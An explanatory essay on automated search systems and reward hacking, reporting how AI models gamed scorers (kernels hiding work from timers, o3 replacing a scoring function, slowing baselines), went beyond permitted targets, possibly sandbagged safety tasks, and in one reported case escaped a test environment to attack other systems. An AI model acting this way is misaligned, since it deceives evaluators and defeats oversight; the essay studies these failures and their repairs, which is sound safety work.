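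Cohen takes this as a reason to expect fewer confined systems in future. If an advanced AI can pick out the useful small problems itself, its owners gain little by confining it to one. Much valuable work also involves dealing with the world directly, and developers will probably build new agents on models that already know about it. Cohen, aiming to err on the side of optimism, gives a 25% chance that a strong bias towards the intended goal would protect at least 35% of very advanced agents whose makers take no special precautions, and a 3% chance that it would protect at least 90% of them. These are personal guesses not based on data, but the reasoning about incentives is sound, because a confined system can still multiply matrices well but would be much less useful for running a business.

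Human authorship isn't sufficient to confine a system either. Thompson's and Layzell's circuits show this for physical scoring, and a general model shows it more broadly. Suppose a person wants a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with fewer than 48 multiplications. They could start a game of TensorGame, or type the request to a language model that can browse the internet and run programs. A person wrote the same objective in both cases. But the language model could look up Kauers and Moosbauer's method, rent more computers, write to a mathematician, or cheat by altering the program that checks its answer, as language-model systems have already done. Its training text describes such actions, so its plans can include them.

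The person could also restrict the language model to playing TensorGame. On each turn it would submit three lists of numbers and get back the new array, while a separate program kept the score. Its moves and score would be as limited as AlphaTensor's, but its look-ahead would not be, because it would still contain information about computers and the people who run them. If those people read its written reasoning, the model would have another way to affect them. Different combinations of the four boundaries can therefore be open, and calling the game "human-written" doesn't show which ones are.

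Human authorship has seemed important because, until recently, it usually came with closed boundaries. Someone who writes a game by hand has to define every state and move, so they leave out whatever seems irrelevant to save work, and the game contains only the problem. Writing a one-sentence request to a general model takes even less effort, but it doesn't exclude anything.

Human authorship is still some evidence that a system will stay confined. The people who wrote TensorGame knew what a move could do because they had defined it, but somebody would have to inspect a machine-written game to find out. For rules as short as TensorGame's, that would take an afternoon, including checking the limits on the search. For a game like AlphaDev's, inspectors would have to decide which processor instructions are safe to run, read the code of the timing service, and check what else in the room could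 affect the clock.

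## How have later systems widened the game?

Researchers have since relaxed the game formulation by changing the penalties for moves, using a model to generate problems, accepting ordinary computer code as a move and, most recently, letting agents decide how to divide a problem into parts. AlphaTensor proposed moves with a network trained only on arrays of numbers, while most of its successors use language models, which start with broad knowledge of the world from their training.

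### The same game with different prices

AlphaTensor-Quantum, which Google DeepMind built with the quantum computing company Quantinuum, plays TensorGame to simplify quantum circuits. A quantum computer stores information in *qubits* and changes it with elementary operations called gates. On machines that correct their own errors, many gates require few resources, but a T gate requires about a hundred times as many as a common two-qubit gate. Engineers therefore want circuits that do the same job with fewer T gates.

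*Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) describes what a circuit's T gates do with a cube of zeros and ones that has one position per qubit along each side. The cube leaves out Clifford gates, which are easier to implement. Each T gate corresponds to a list u of zeros and ones and contributes the term u ⊗ u ⊗ u, and the cube is the sum of these terms modulo 2. Two circuits with the same cube do the same job, apart from Clifford gates, so a sum with fewer terms gives a circuit with fewer T gates.

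The rules are almost the same as in the original game, including the reward of −1 for each move. But a move is now one list instead of three, which reduces the number of possible moves for N qubits from 2^(3N) to 2^N. This helped the team handle cubes with up to 72 positions along each side, compared with 25 for AlphaTensor.

The Toffoli gate, for example, flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Its cube is 3 × 3 × 3 and has six ones, in the cells whose three positions all differ. The player can clear it with the seven non-zero lists of three bits: 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011 and 111. Only 111 puts a one in cell (1, 2, 3). Two of the lists put a one in cell (1, 1, 2) and four put a one in cell (1, 1, 1), but these cancel because even numbers are zero modulo 2. The seven lists give seven T gates and a return of −7.

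Engineers can use spare qubits and measurements to build a Toffoli gate with about the same resources as two T gates. TensorGame has no move for such a construction, or *gadget*, so Ruiz and colleagues account for it in the reward. After every move, the scorer checks whether the last seven moves make a Toffoli gate. If they do, the seventh earns +4 instead of −1, so the seven moves total −2 instead of −7. A similar rule changes the total for another gate from −3 to −2. The player gets no other information about gadgets and has to learn from its scores which sequences to complete. A longer solution can now score higher, since fourteen moves that make two Toffoli gates total −4, while five moves that make no gadget total −5.

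These are some of the results, measured in T gates or their equivalent:

| Circuit | Best earlier method, no gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, no gadgets | Original circuit with gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum with gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication in a field of 2⁴ elements | 47 | 39 | 32 | 18 |
| Multiplication in a field of 2⁸ elements | 214 | 123 | 128 | 58 |
| VBE-Adder₃ | 20 | 19 | 20 | 6 |
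| Grover₅ | 44 | 152 | 96 | 66 |
| QCLA-Mod₇ | 165 | 199 | 118 | 122 |

The last two circuits were too large to optimise whole, so the team split them into pieces and optimised each separately. This probably explains the poor results.

AlphaTensor-Quantum did best on finite-field multiplication, which matters in cryptography. The original circuits use m² Toffoli gates for a field of 2^m elements, and the optimised ones use roughly m^1.58. That is the growth rate of Karatsuba's method, which is well known on ordinary computers but had not been reported for quantum circuits of this kind. For binary addition, AlphaTensor-Quantum halved the number of Toffoli gates, matching a circuit that relies on a technique invented more than a decade after the original design. The technique was not given to the player, but people had set how much a gadget was worth in the scoring, and without that rule, finding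 one would not have improved the player's score.

The search took about eight hours for the addition circuits, much longer than earlier methods take. *Reusability Report* (2025) tried to reproduce the work and got higher counts than the original for two small circuits with gadgets. For one of them, the player trained on that circuit alone because data for the others was unavailable.

### A million problems and one referee

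AlphaTensor-Quantum still plays one kind of game, but AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics in general. It works in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step.

domrigby's *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a post by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser, describes the game. The state is an unfinished proof. A move is a *tactic*, a command such as "use induction", and Lean works out what remains to be proved afterwards. Suppose the goal is to show that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every n. The induction tactic replaces it with two goals: prove the formula for the first number, and prove that if it holds for n it also holds for n + 1. A chess move leads to one new position, but this move leads to two, and the player has to win both. AlphaProof's search therefore judges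 such a move by the harder of the resulting goals.

A player needs many problems to practise on, and people had written relatively little mathematics in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the team trained a version of Gemini, the company's general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement, and every success became training data for its own language model.

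Some translations were presumably wrong. If the translator leaves out "positive" from a problem about positive whole numbers, the result is a different statement and perhaps a false one. It is still precise, though, and Lean checks a proof or disproof of it just as strictly. Bad translations may waste effort on trivial problems, but they can't teach the player that an invalid proof is valid. As with AlphaTensor's practice tensors, nobody has to inspect the problems one by one.

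A wrong translation matters much more in a real contest, since the system could spend days proving the wrong theorem. People translated the Olympiad problems by hand.

AlphaProof also trained during the contest, on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. In game terms, it created new starting positions for itself but couldn't change the rules. Rute (2024), in a forum for Lean users, reports examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. The system might try to prove the statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. A proof for even numbers doesn't settle the original question, but finding it may teach the network a step that the full proof needs.

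AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. A companion system solved a geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems.

Later systems have surpassed that result, and AlphaZero's training is largely no longer needed in this game. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two later systems that each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which a general language model with no special training writes Lean code, reads the checker's error messages and tries again. The service has proved 670 of the 672 problems in a collection from past Putnam contests. *Eureka* also discusses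 AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind agent that settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic write-and-check loop also settled all nine, but cost more to run on the hardest ones.

Some later systems still use tree search, including Aristotle, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. But Lean has stayed in use across several very different systems, much as the matrix multiplication tensor did. A strict checker is useful to any system that can learn from having its errors rejected.

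### When a move is an edit to a program

FunSearch, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, had a language model write new versions of a single Python function, usually 10 to 20 lines long. It ran and scored each version, then gave the best ones back to the model as examples. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its much larger successor. FunSearch used small models trained only on code and needed millions of attempts, while AlphaEvolve uses general models and can manage with thousands. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language, and its tests may run for hours on many chips, whereas FunSearch's tests had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

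Both systems use evolutionary search, the family of methods that produced Thompson's tone-detecting circuit, but a language model proposes the changes instead of making them at random. Unlike AlphaZero, they have no value network or Monte Carlo tree search, and the language model's parameters don't change in response to the results.

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a complete program, however poor, and marks the parts that may change. The person also writes a scorer, a function called *evaluate* that runs the program and returns one or more numbers. The system then repeats these steps:

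1. It picks an earlier program to improve and several others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, along with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model proposes changes, each giving a passage to find and the text to replace it with.
4. The scorer runs the changed program, starting with easy tests so that failures cost little.
5. The system stores the program and its scores in a database.

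AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs, not just the best ones, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that helps later. In the original version, a fast Gemini model made most of the suggestions, and a slower, more capable model occasionally made better ones. When the team gave the model the same starting program every time, so that it couldn't build on earlier results, performance dropped on both problems they tested. It also dropped when they removed the background information from the prompt. On matrix multiplication, using only a small model lowered performance too, so AlphaEvolve depends on what the models already know as well as on the scorer's feedback.

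In TensorGame, people had to decide in advance what a solution is made of, whereas AlphaEvolve's users can choose to evolve a mathematical object directly, a function that constructs it, or a program that searches for it. To find the 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices described earlier, the team evolved a search program. The language models rewrote how that program started, what it penalised and how it added randomness. Fawzi and colleagues had designed all of these themselves for AlphaTensor.

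Models can write parts of the formulation. AlphaEvolve can optionally use a language model to write instructions for the prompts, and a model to grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as a program's simplicity. Grading by a model makes the scores less certain than in TensorGame, where subtraction determined every score.

### Scheduling jobs and tuning kernels

Google's data centres run a constant stream of jobs, each of which needs some processor time and some memory. If a machine runs out of processors while it still has plenty of memory, no new job can use that memory. AlphaEvolve's task was to write the formula that ranks the machines with room for a job. It found

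score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to the scheduler's other aims.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, so m is only 0.1 and the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. A has the higher score, so it gets the job. Two such jobs would fill A exactly, but on B they would use all the free processors and leave 64 gigabytes idle. The fractions m/c and c/m penalise this kind of imbalance.

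The scorer was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centres. The team tested the formula on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, then introduced it everywhere. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that measurements afterwards showed the formula recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and that it had been in use for over a year by May 2025. A bad formula could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it, because the scheduler excludes those machines before ranking the rest.

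Novikov and colleagues considered deep reinforcement learning, the approach behind MuZero's video controller, but chose AlphaEvolve instead. AlphaEvolve performed better and produced a few lines of code that engineers could read, debug and predict. Although its moves are far less constrained than MuZero's, its output was much easier to inspect than MuZero's network.

The other main engineering result concerns *kernels*, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. A kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote rules for choosing the size, and the scorer measured running time on real TPUs. The search used half of the matrix shapes engineers had collected, and the other half were kept for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new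 rules than with the experts' rules. The new rules changed only how the work was divided, so the kernel still performed the same mathematical operation.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel used in language models, by 32% by editing compiler-generated code. The scorer compared the edited code's results with the original's on random inputs. Since this can't prove that the two always agree, human experts checked the final version for all possible inputs. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a chip design, although Google's design software independently caught them at a later stage.

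The faster matrix kernel cut the training time of Gemini, the model that proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, by 1%. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say that each round of this feedback takes months. Faster training doesn't by itself make the next model better at writing programs. They suggest improving future models more directly by training them on what AlphaEvolve finds, so that a model could reach in one attempt what now takes a long search.

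By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The company also credits the system with a 20% cut in the extra data that Spanner, one of its databases, writes to storage. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) note in an update to their announcement that AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026.

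Those customers still have to design the scorer, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The service provides the language models, the database and the program that builds the prompts. Designing the scorer can be the hardest part. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement says that the team set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, since a person can write a first scorer in an afternoon and discover only from the results what it left out.

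### Goals stated in words

In 1980 Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether a sum of the form 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational (not exactly equal to any fraction) when the a's are whole numbers that grow extremely fast. Nobody had turned this question into a game with a list of moves. Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini, solved the main case by itself. This was one of four Erdős problems that DeepMind reported solving this way in December 2025.

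In *LeanMarathon* (2026), agents take such a result from a written paper and prove it in Lean. People give the system the paper and a separate file stating the exact theorems to prove. The agents then build a *blueprint*, a network of smaller statements that lead to the targets, and prove each one. For the Erdős–Graham paper, they produced 111 lemmas and theorems in 8,513 lines of code. Two more blueprints, from a paper on other Erdős problems, contain 44 and 147 lemmas and theorems. The three blueprints together cover all seven target theorems with no gaps.

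Each lemma is a small game that the agents set up themselves, with a starting position and strict automatic checking. AlphaProof's variations were practice problems, but a lemma has to help prove the target. A false lemma can't be proved, and a true but irrelevant one leaves the target unproved. Agents can therefore choose the subproblems freely as long as they can't change the target. Keeping the targets in a separate file gives the automatic checks a fixed version to compare the result with.

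AlphaProof Nexus can also fill in part of the statement it has to prove. *h1* (2026) explains that users give it a Lean file with some regions marked for the proof and others marked for values in the statement, including whether a conjecture is true or false. Users can therefore ask a question without already knowing the answer.

The same approach works for some software. *Eureka* accepts a Lean description of what a program must do, with the program missing, and returns the program and a proof that it fits the description. It completed 850 of 866 tasks in program verification. The person's job is then to get the description right. For a sorting program, the description must require the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the description.

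Most requests for software come with no such description. An agent told to make a website load faster would have to choose which pages to measure, on what kind of connection, and which features it must not break. If it also wrote the tests, a misunderstanding about what the user wanted could appear in both the code and the tests, and the code would pass. The agent in *LeanMarathon* also divides up the work, but under a much stricter arrangement.

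### Who writes the rules now?

The division of labour has shifted as follows:

| | AlphaTensor-Quantum | AlphaProof | AlphaEvolve | LeanMarathon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | People define the cube | Lean defines proof positions; a model translates most starting problems | A person writes the first program; models write the rest | Agents write the lemmas |
| Moves | People allow one list of bits | Lean's tactics | Any edit inside the marked code | New statements and proofs in Lean |
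| Reward | People set the cost of moves and gadgets | Lean accepts or rejects the proof | The user's scorer, sometimes with grades from a model | Lean checks the proofs of the targets |
| Constraints | Move limit | Rules of Lean | Marked regions and the user's tests | Fixed targets and automatic checks |
| What the proposer knew beforehand | Nothing outside the game | What its language model learned in earlier training | General knowledge and programming | General knowledge, programming and the paper |

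FunSearch would fit in AlphaEvolve's column, with one short function as the marked code and a model that knew mainly programming.

AlphaProof's language model may have been trained on text about many things besides mathematics, but its search can only apply tactics to a proof. AlphaEvolve combines broad knowledge with moves that are programs. In the scheduling task, the result was one formula that only ranked machines. In other tasks the language model may rewrite whole files, and what the new programs can access depends on the computer that runs them. Determining what such a system can do therefore requires inspecting that computer as well as the scorer.

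## What happens when a system can affect its own scoring?

AlphaEvolve's moves are pieces of code, and its scorer has to run them. A program that shares a computer with its scorer may be able to raise its score without doing its job any better. Researchers speak of *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The term covers three failures, which the cashier paying out 12 in as few coins as possible can illustrate:

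- *Omission*: the score leaves out something people want. The cashier always pays with 6s, and the shop runs out of them.
- *Loophole*: a mistake in the scorer lets a permitted move earn too much. If the scorer counts a paper roll of twelve 1s as one coin, the cashier pays with a roll.
- *Tampering*: the system changes the scorer or something the scorer relies on. The cashier rewrites the tally.

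The scores in all three original games left something out. AlphaTensor's count of multiplications doesn't measure rounding errors, AlphaDev's count of instructions doesn't measure how well a program will translate into C++, and MuZero-RC's PSNR doesn't measure which errors viewers notice.

Loopholes were rarer because the multiplication and sorting algorithms had to pass exact checks. The exceptions were AlphaDev's number decoder, which had to pass only 80 tests, and AlphaTensor's speed reward, which an algorithm could have raised by heating the chip.

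The players could not tamper with their scoring in any of these games, because they could choose only lists of numbers, quantization parameters or a few harmless instructions. A language model that writes ordinary code has no such limits unless somebody imposes them.

### Kernels that were fast only on paper

The best-documented cases come from speeding up code for graphics chips, a task that AlphaTensor, through its second reward, and AlphaEvolve also worked on. Many of these cases involve KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a piece of neural-network code, and the player tries to write a faster replacement in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. The scorer checks that the two versions give nearly the same output, then divides the old running time by the new one, so a score of 2 means the replacement runs twice as fast.

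In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system in which language models wrote kernels and received the fastest correct ones back as examples. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat the original code on 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was reported as 1.52 times, with speedups of more than 50 times on a few. Lange, Prasad and colleagues also released over 17,000 kernels that they described as verified.

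Within days, Sakana AI admitted that some of the results were false. Outsiders had failed to confirm the speedups, and Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined the kernels. The company said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and could sometimes avoid the correctness check (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a similar exploit, in which the kernel does nothing and the scorer reads the correct answer that the original code has left in the same memory.

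Sakana AI's researchers then rewrote the paper to focus on the problem. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer version of the system averaged a speedup of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 after the researchers excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had scored between 50 and 120. The new scorer tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting conditions and measures its running time in more than one way.

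### Four ways to beat one scorer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used reinforcement learning, so that a successful cheat also trained the model to cheat again. Their reward was the KernelBench speedup. Early in training, 82 of the 250 kernels moved work to an extra *stream*, one of several queues of work that a graphics chip can process at once. The scorer timed only the main stream. The overall speedup appeared to be 18, although the kernels did the actual work no faster. These are the four hacks that Li and colleagues describe:

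| What the kernel did | Why the score rose | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ran work on an extra stream | The scorer timed only the main stream | Wait for all streams before stopping the clock |
| Returned an object that would calculate the answer later | The calculation happened during the correctness check, after timing | Accept only a finished result stored in memory |
| Reduced the size of the problem | A smaller problem takes less time | Forbid it in the instructions |
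| Reused a stored answer for a new input | The error was occasionally small enough to pass | Forbid it in the instructions |

GitHub users, not Li and colleagues, found the delayed calculation. The team says that changing the model's instructions was not enough to stop the use of extra streams, and that the timing code had to change. They also had a second model inspect any kernel whose reward jumped and compare it with the three most similar past hacks. They capped very large rewards so that no single success dominated training.

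The final system has a mean speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. The median is probably the better guide, because the mean covers all 250 tasks, including some of the kind that Lange and colleagues threw out.

A system can get a very high score without cheating. In one task, the original code turns a list of N numbers into an N × N matrix with those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then multiplies it by an N × M matrix. That takes N²M multiplications. Multiplying each row of the second matrix by the corresponding number in the list gives the same result with only NM multiplications. The trained model found this shortcut, and the code ran 64 times as fast. The improvement is real, but it mostly reflects how wasteful the original code was. Whether it counts as a success depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

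### Changing the scorer

The hacks above mostly exploited things the scorer failed to check. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, documents tampering with the scorer itself in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, o3 wrote a program that searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The program also switched off the command that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

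o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of METR's tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. In the second set, the model could read the whole scoring program, which METR thinks made cheating easier and may also have suggested the idea. Those tasks may simply have been harder, too. METR found the cases by reading runs with suspiciously high scores and by having another model flag runs for people to check. When METR compared the two methods on an earlier model, each missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates may be higher.

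o3 received no reward in these tests because METR was not training it. METR explains the cheating as something o3 learned from similar tasks during training.

Some tampering raises the score by slowing the baseline. KernelBench's score is a ratio to the original code's speed, so a player can improve it by making that code slower. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that did this and got a reported speedup of 93,862. AlphaTensor's speed reward was also a ratio to a baseline, so it had the same weakness, but AlphaTensor could have exploited it only by accident.

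### Loopholes in mathematics

Mathematical scorers can have flaws too. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The team also saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scorer.

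One cause was that the scorer checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a problem requires a curve that never goes below zero, and the scorer tests it at 1,000 points. A curve that dips below zero between those points will pass, and if the dips help the score, the search will tend to find them. Another cause was that part of the set-up used cheap language models, whose answers were unreliable.

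In some problems, people had a reason to loosen the score. Georgiev and colleagues wanted to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. The number of touching pairs is an exact score, but it doesn't change as a near miss gets closer. A score based on the distances between the cylinders gave faster and better results. The looser score helps the search as long as somebody applies the exact test at the end.

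Proofs safeguarded the most important results. For example, AlphaEvolve searched for small *Kakeya sets*, collections of points on a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, a Google system wrote a proof that AlphaEvolve's construction always works, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

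### Figures from 2026

AI companies now report on reward hacking in *system cards*, the documents that describe how they tested a model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for tasks that are impossible to solve honestly. Each percentage is the share of attempts in which the model cheated:

| Impossible task | Model | Ordinary instructions | Told not to cheat |
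|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every case. Telling a model not to cheat usually helped, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the computer tasks after the warning. METR had similarly found that, on one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of attempts under the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 attempts for each wording, the differences could be chance, but the warnings clearly didn't solve the problem.

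OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a larger improvement. On difficult or impossible tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to work on in 48% of cases when OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a good result, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary use than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that a model may recognise a test and that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Transformer quotes a person who works on monitoring at OpenAI and worries that Astra deliberately does badly on safety tasks it dislikes.

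Models cheat on realistic tasks as well as impossible ones. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes models exploiting the scorer on realistic problems that ask them to speed up code. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but good evidence that their methods are more sophisticated. Anthropic says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance, and that the company is repairing or removing the training tasks that encourage it.

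### Which of the old safeguards still work?

The three original teams protected their results with exact checks, tests on new data, careful timing and human review. All of these still help, but not always against the same problem.

Exact checks carry over best to systems in which a language model makes the proposals. If the model proposes 47 terms for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, subtracting them from the cube and checking that only zeros remain is as conclusive as it was for AlphaTensor. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) points out that if the checker is correct, the proposals can come from any method.

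Kernels are harder to check because the scorer has to allow for small rounding differences and can't try every input. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a kernel that passed KernelBench's random tests although it lacked a necessary safeguard between parallel threads. An ordinary bug like this can get through without anyone trying to cheat.

Formal methods can close some of these gaps. *KernelArmor* (2026) applies them to 1,370 CUDA kernels to try to prove that each kernel uses memory correctly and that its threads don't interfere with each other. The proofs depend on stated assumptions about the inputs and the libraries that the kernel calls, and some attempts are inconclusive. The study also repeatedly found surrounding code that accepts inputs the fast kernel was never designed for. Even a complete proof of this kind establishes only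 that the kernel is safe to run, not that it calculates the right result.

Testing on new data exposes programs that fit the old data too closely. Lange and colleagues tried their kernels on input sizes that the search had not used. The kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while those for a larger piece of a neural network kept it. Comparing results across benchmarks can also reveal a leak. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a model at the AI company Poolside that improved by 20% on one programming benchmark over a weekend but did not improve on others. The task files still contained each software project's history, and the team fixed the leak.

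A held-out test needs a scorer without the original's flaws, because new data won't reveal a hack that works on any data. The CUDA-L1 kernels that used extra streams, for example, would have produced false timings with the same timer on every possible input.

Timing has a similar limitation. The AlphaTensor and AlphaDev teams repeated their measurements to remove noise. Li and colleagues also gave each kernel its own chip, ran it against the original in random order for 30 minutes, and repeated any surprising result on a second chip. These precautions deal with random errors, but they don't catch a kernel that hides its work from the timer, because it produces the same false result every time. The timer must also run where the program can't modify it, for instance in a separate process.

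Human review caught both the Sakana exploit and the delayed calculation in CUDA-L1. This worked because people could read the code, which they can't do as easily with a trained network like MuZero-RC. But 17,000 kernels are too many to read closely, and METR notes that it can take specialist knowledge to tell a clever improvement from a hack. Lange and colleagues trained language models to do some of the checking. The models classified between 73% and 82% of kernels correctly, on sets where guessing would get about half right. That makes them useful for discarding bad kernels before a resource-intensive test, but they are not accurate enough to certify the winning kernel.

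When reviewers find a hack, METR advises repairing the scorer. It is easier to penalise the model each time a monitor catches it cheating, but this rewards any cheating the monitor misses, so the model may learn to hide it.

### A correct answer from an unconfined solver

Suppose someone asks an AI system with internet access for a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2 with 46 multiplications, one fewer than the record. The system breaks into a mathematician's computer, finds an unpublished solution and submits it. The checker subtracts the 46 terms, gets a cube of zeros and correctly accepts the answer, since the algorithm works no matter where it came from.

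Lean, too, checks only the proof. Hartnett writes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that proof checkers can give "ironclad assurances" that a proof is valid. Those assurances don't cover what the system read, which computers it used or whom it contacted while looking for the proof.

This distinction had no practical importance for AlphaTensor, since a player that can only subtract terms has no improper way to find them. It matters for general models, which have already produced good answers by bad methods. Rogero describes a review by Cursor, a company that makes programming software, of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions to a set of software problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of them as known solutions that Opus had retrieved rather than worked out. An engineer with a broken program might be happy with a retrieved fix, but retrieval makes the test useless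 as a measure of programming skill. In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, apparently to cheat on the test.

No improvement to the answer checker would prevent such an attack. Confining the solver requires measures such as blocking its network access, making some files read-only and recording what it does. The checker needs some of the same protection, because a solver that can replace Lean with a program that always prints "correct" could pass without a proof.

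### Can better scorers keep these systems tools?

One side of the debate treats most of these failures as engineering mistakes. The scorers were carelessly written, and once people repaired them, the systems went back to producing faster code. If the scorer is sound and the system has access only to what the job requires, it shouldn't matter much whether the player is a small network or a general model. AlphaEvolve's mathematical results support this view, because people could check the winning constructions even though the search had sometimes cheated.

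The other side thinks general knowledge changes the problem. A player like AlphaDev could find a loophole only by stumbling on it, and a random series of instructions will practically never search a scorer for the right answer. A language model already knows what a timer is and where programs store their results. It may also understand that it's doing the wrong thing. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. On this view, people can't list every exploit in advance, and a model with open-ended moves will find one they missed. New exploits kept appearing in KernelBench after the Stanford lab had patched the old ones, which supports this view.

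The most useful evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues, who tried to repair scorers automatically. One language model looked for exploits, another patched them, and an honest solution had to keep passing. They then told stronger models to cheat and counted the successes, both on KernelBench and on Terminal Bench, a collection of varied jobs that an agent does by typing commands:

| Attack | KernelBench, before and after repair | Terminal Bench, before and after repair |
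|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, using known exploits | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without hints | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without hints | 61% → 0% | Not tested |

The KernelBench column is hard to reconcile with the claim that general knowledge alone defeats any scorer, because Gemini and Claude know a great deal about computers and still failed when they tried to cheat. The claim that better scorers are enough is just as hard to reconcile with the Terminal Bench column, where the same repair method left many of the known exploits working.

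The most likely reason for the difference is that the KernelBench tasks used share one scorer and one definition of success, which is to match the original code's output in less time, so a fix for one task also protects the others. Terminal Bench tasks have little in common, so each needs its own test of whether the agent really did the work.

The comparison has weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues concentrated their KernelBench evaluation on a single task because all the tasks use the same scorer. The repairs also blocked a legitimate way of loading CUDA code, which the non-cheating solution used for checking did not need, so some of the added safety came from removing legitimate options. And the 0% result means that these models found no exploit in their attempts, which is weaker than AlphaTensor's guarantee that no legal move can reach the scorer. A cleaner experiment would keep the model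 and the task fixed and change only the model's permissions. For example, the model could submit a kernel as text in one version and control the whole test computer in the other.
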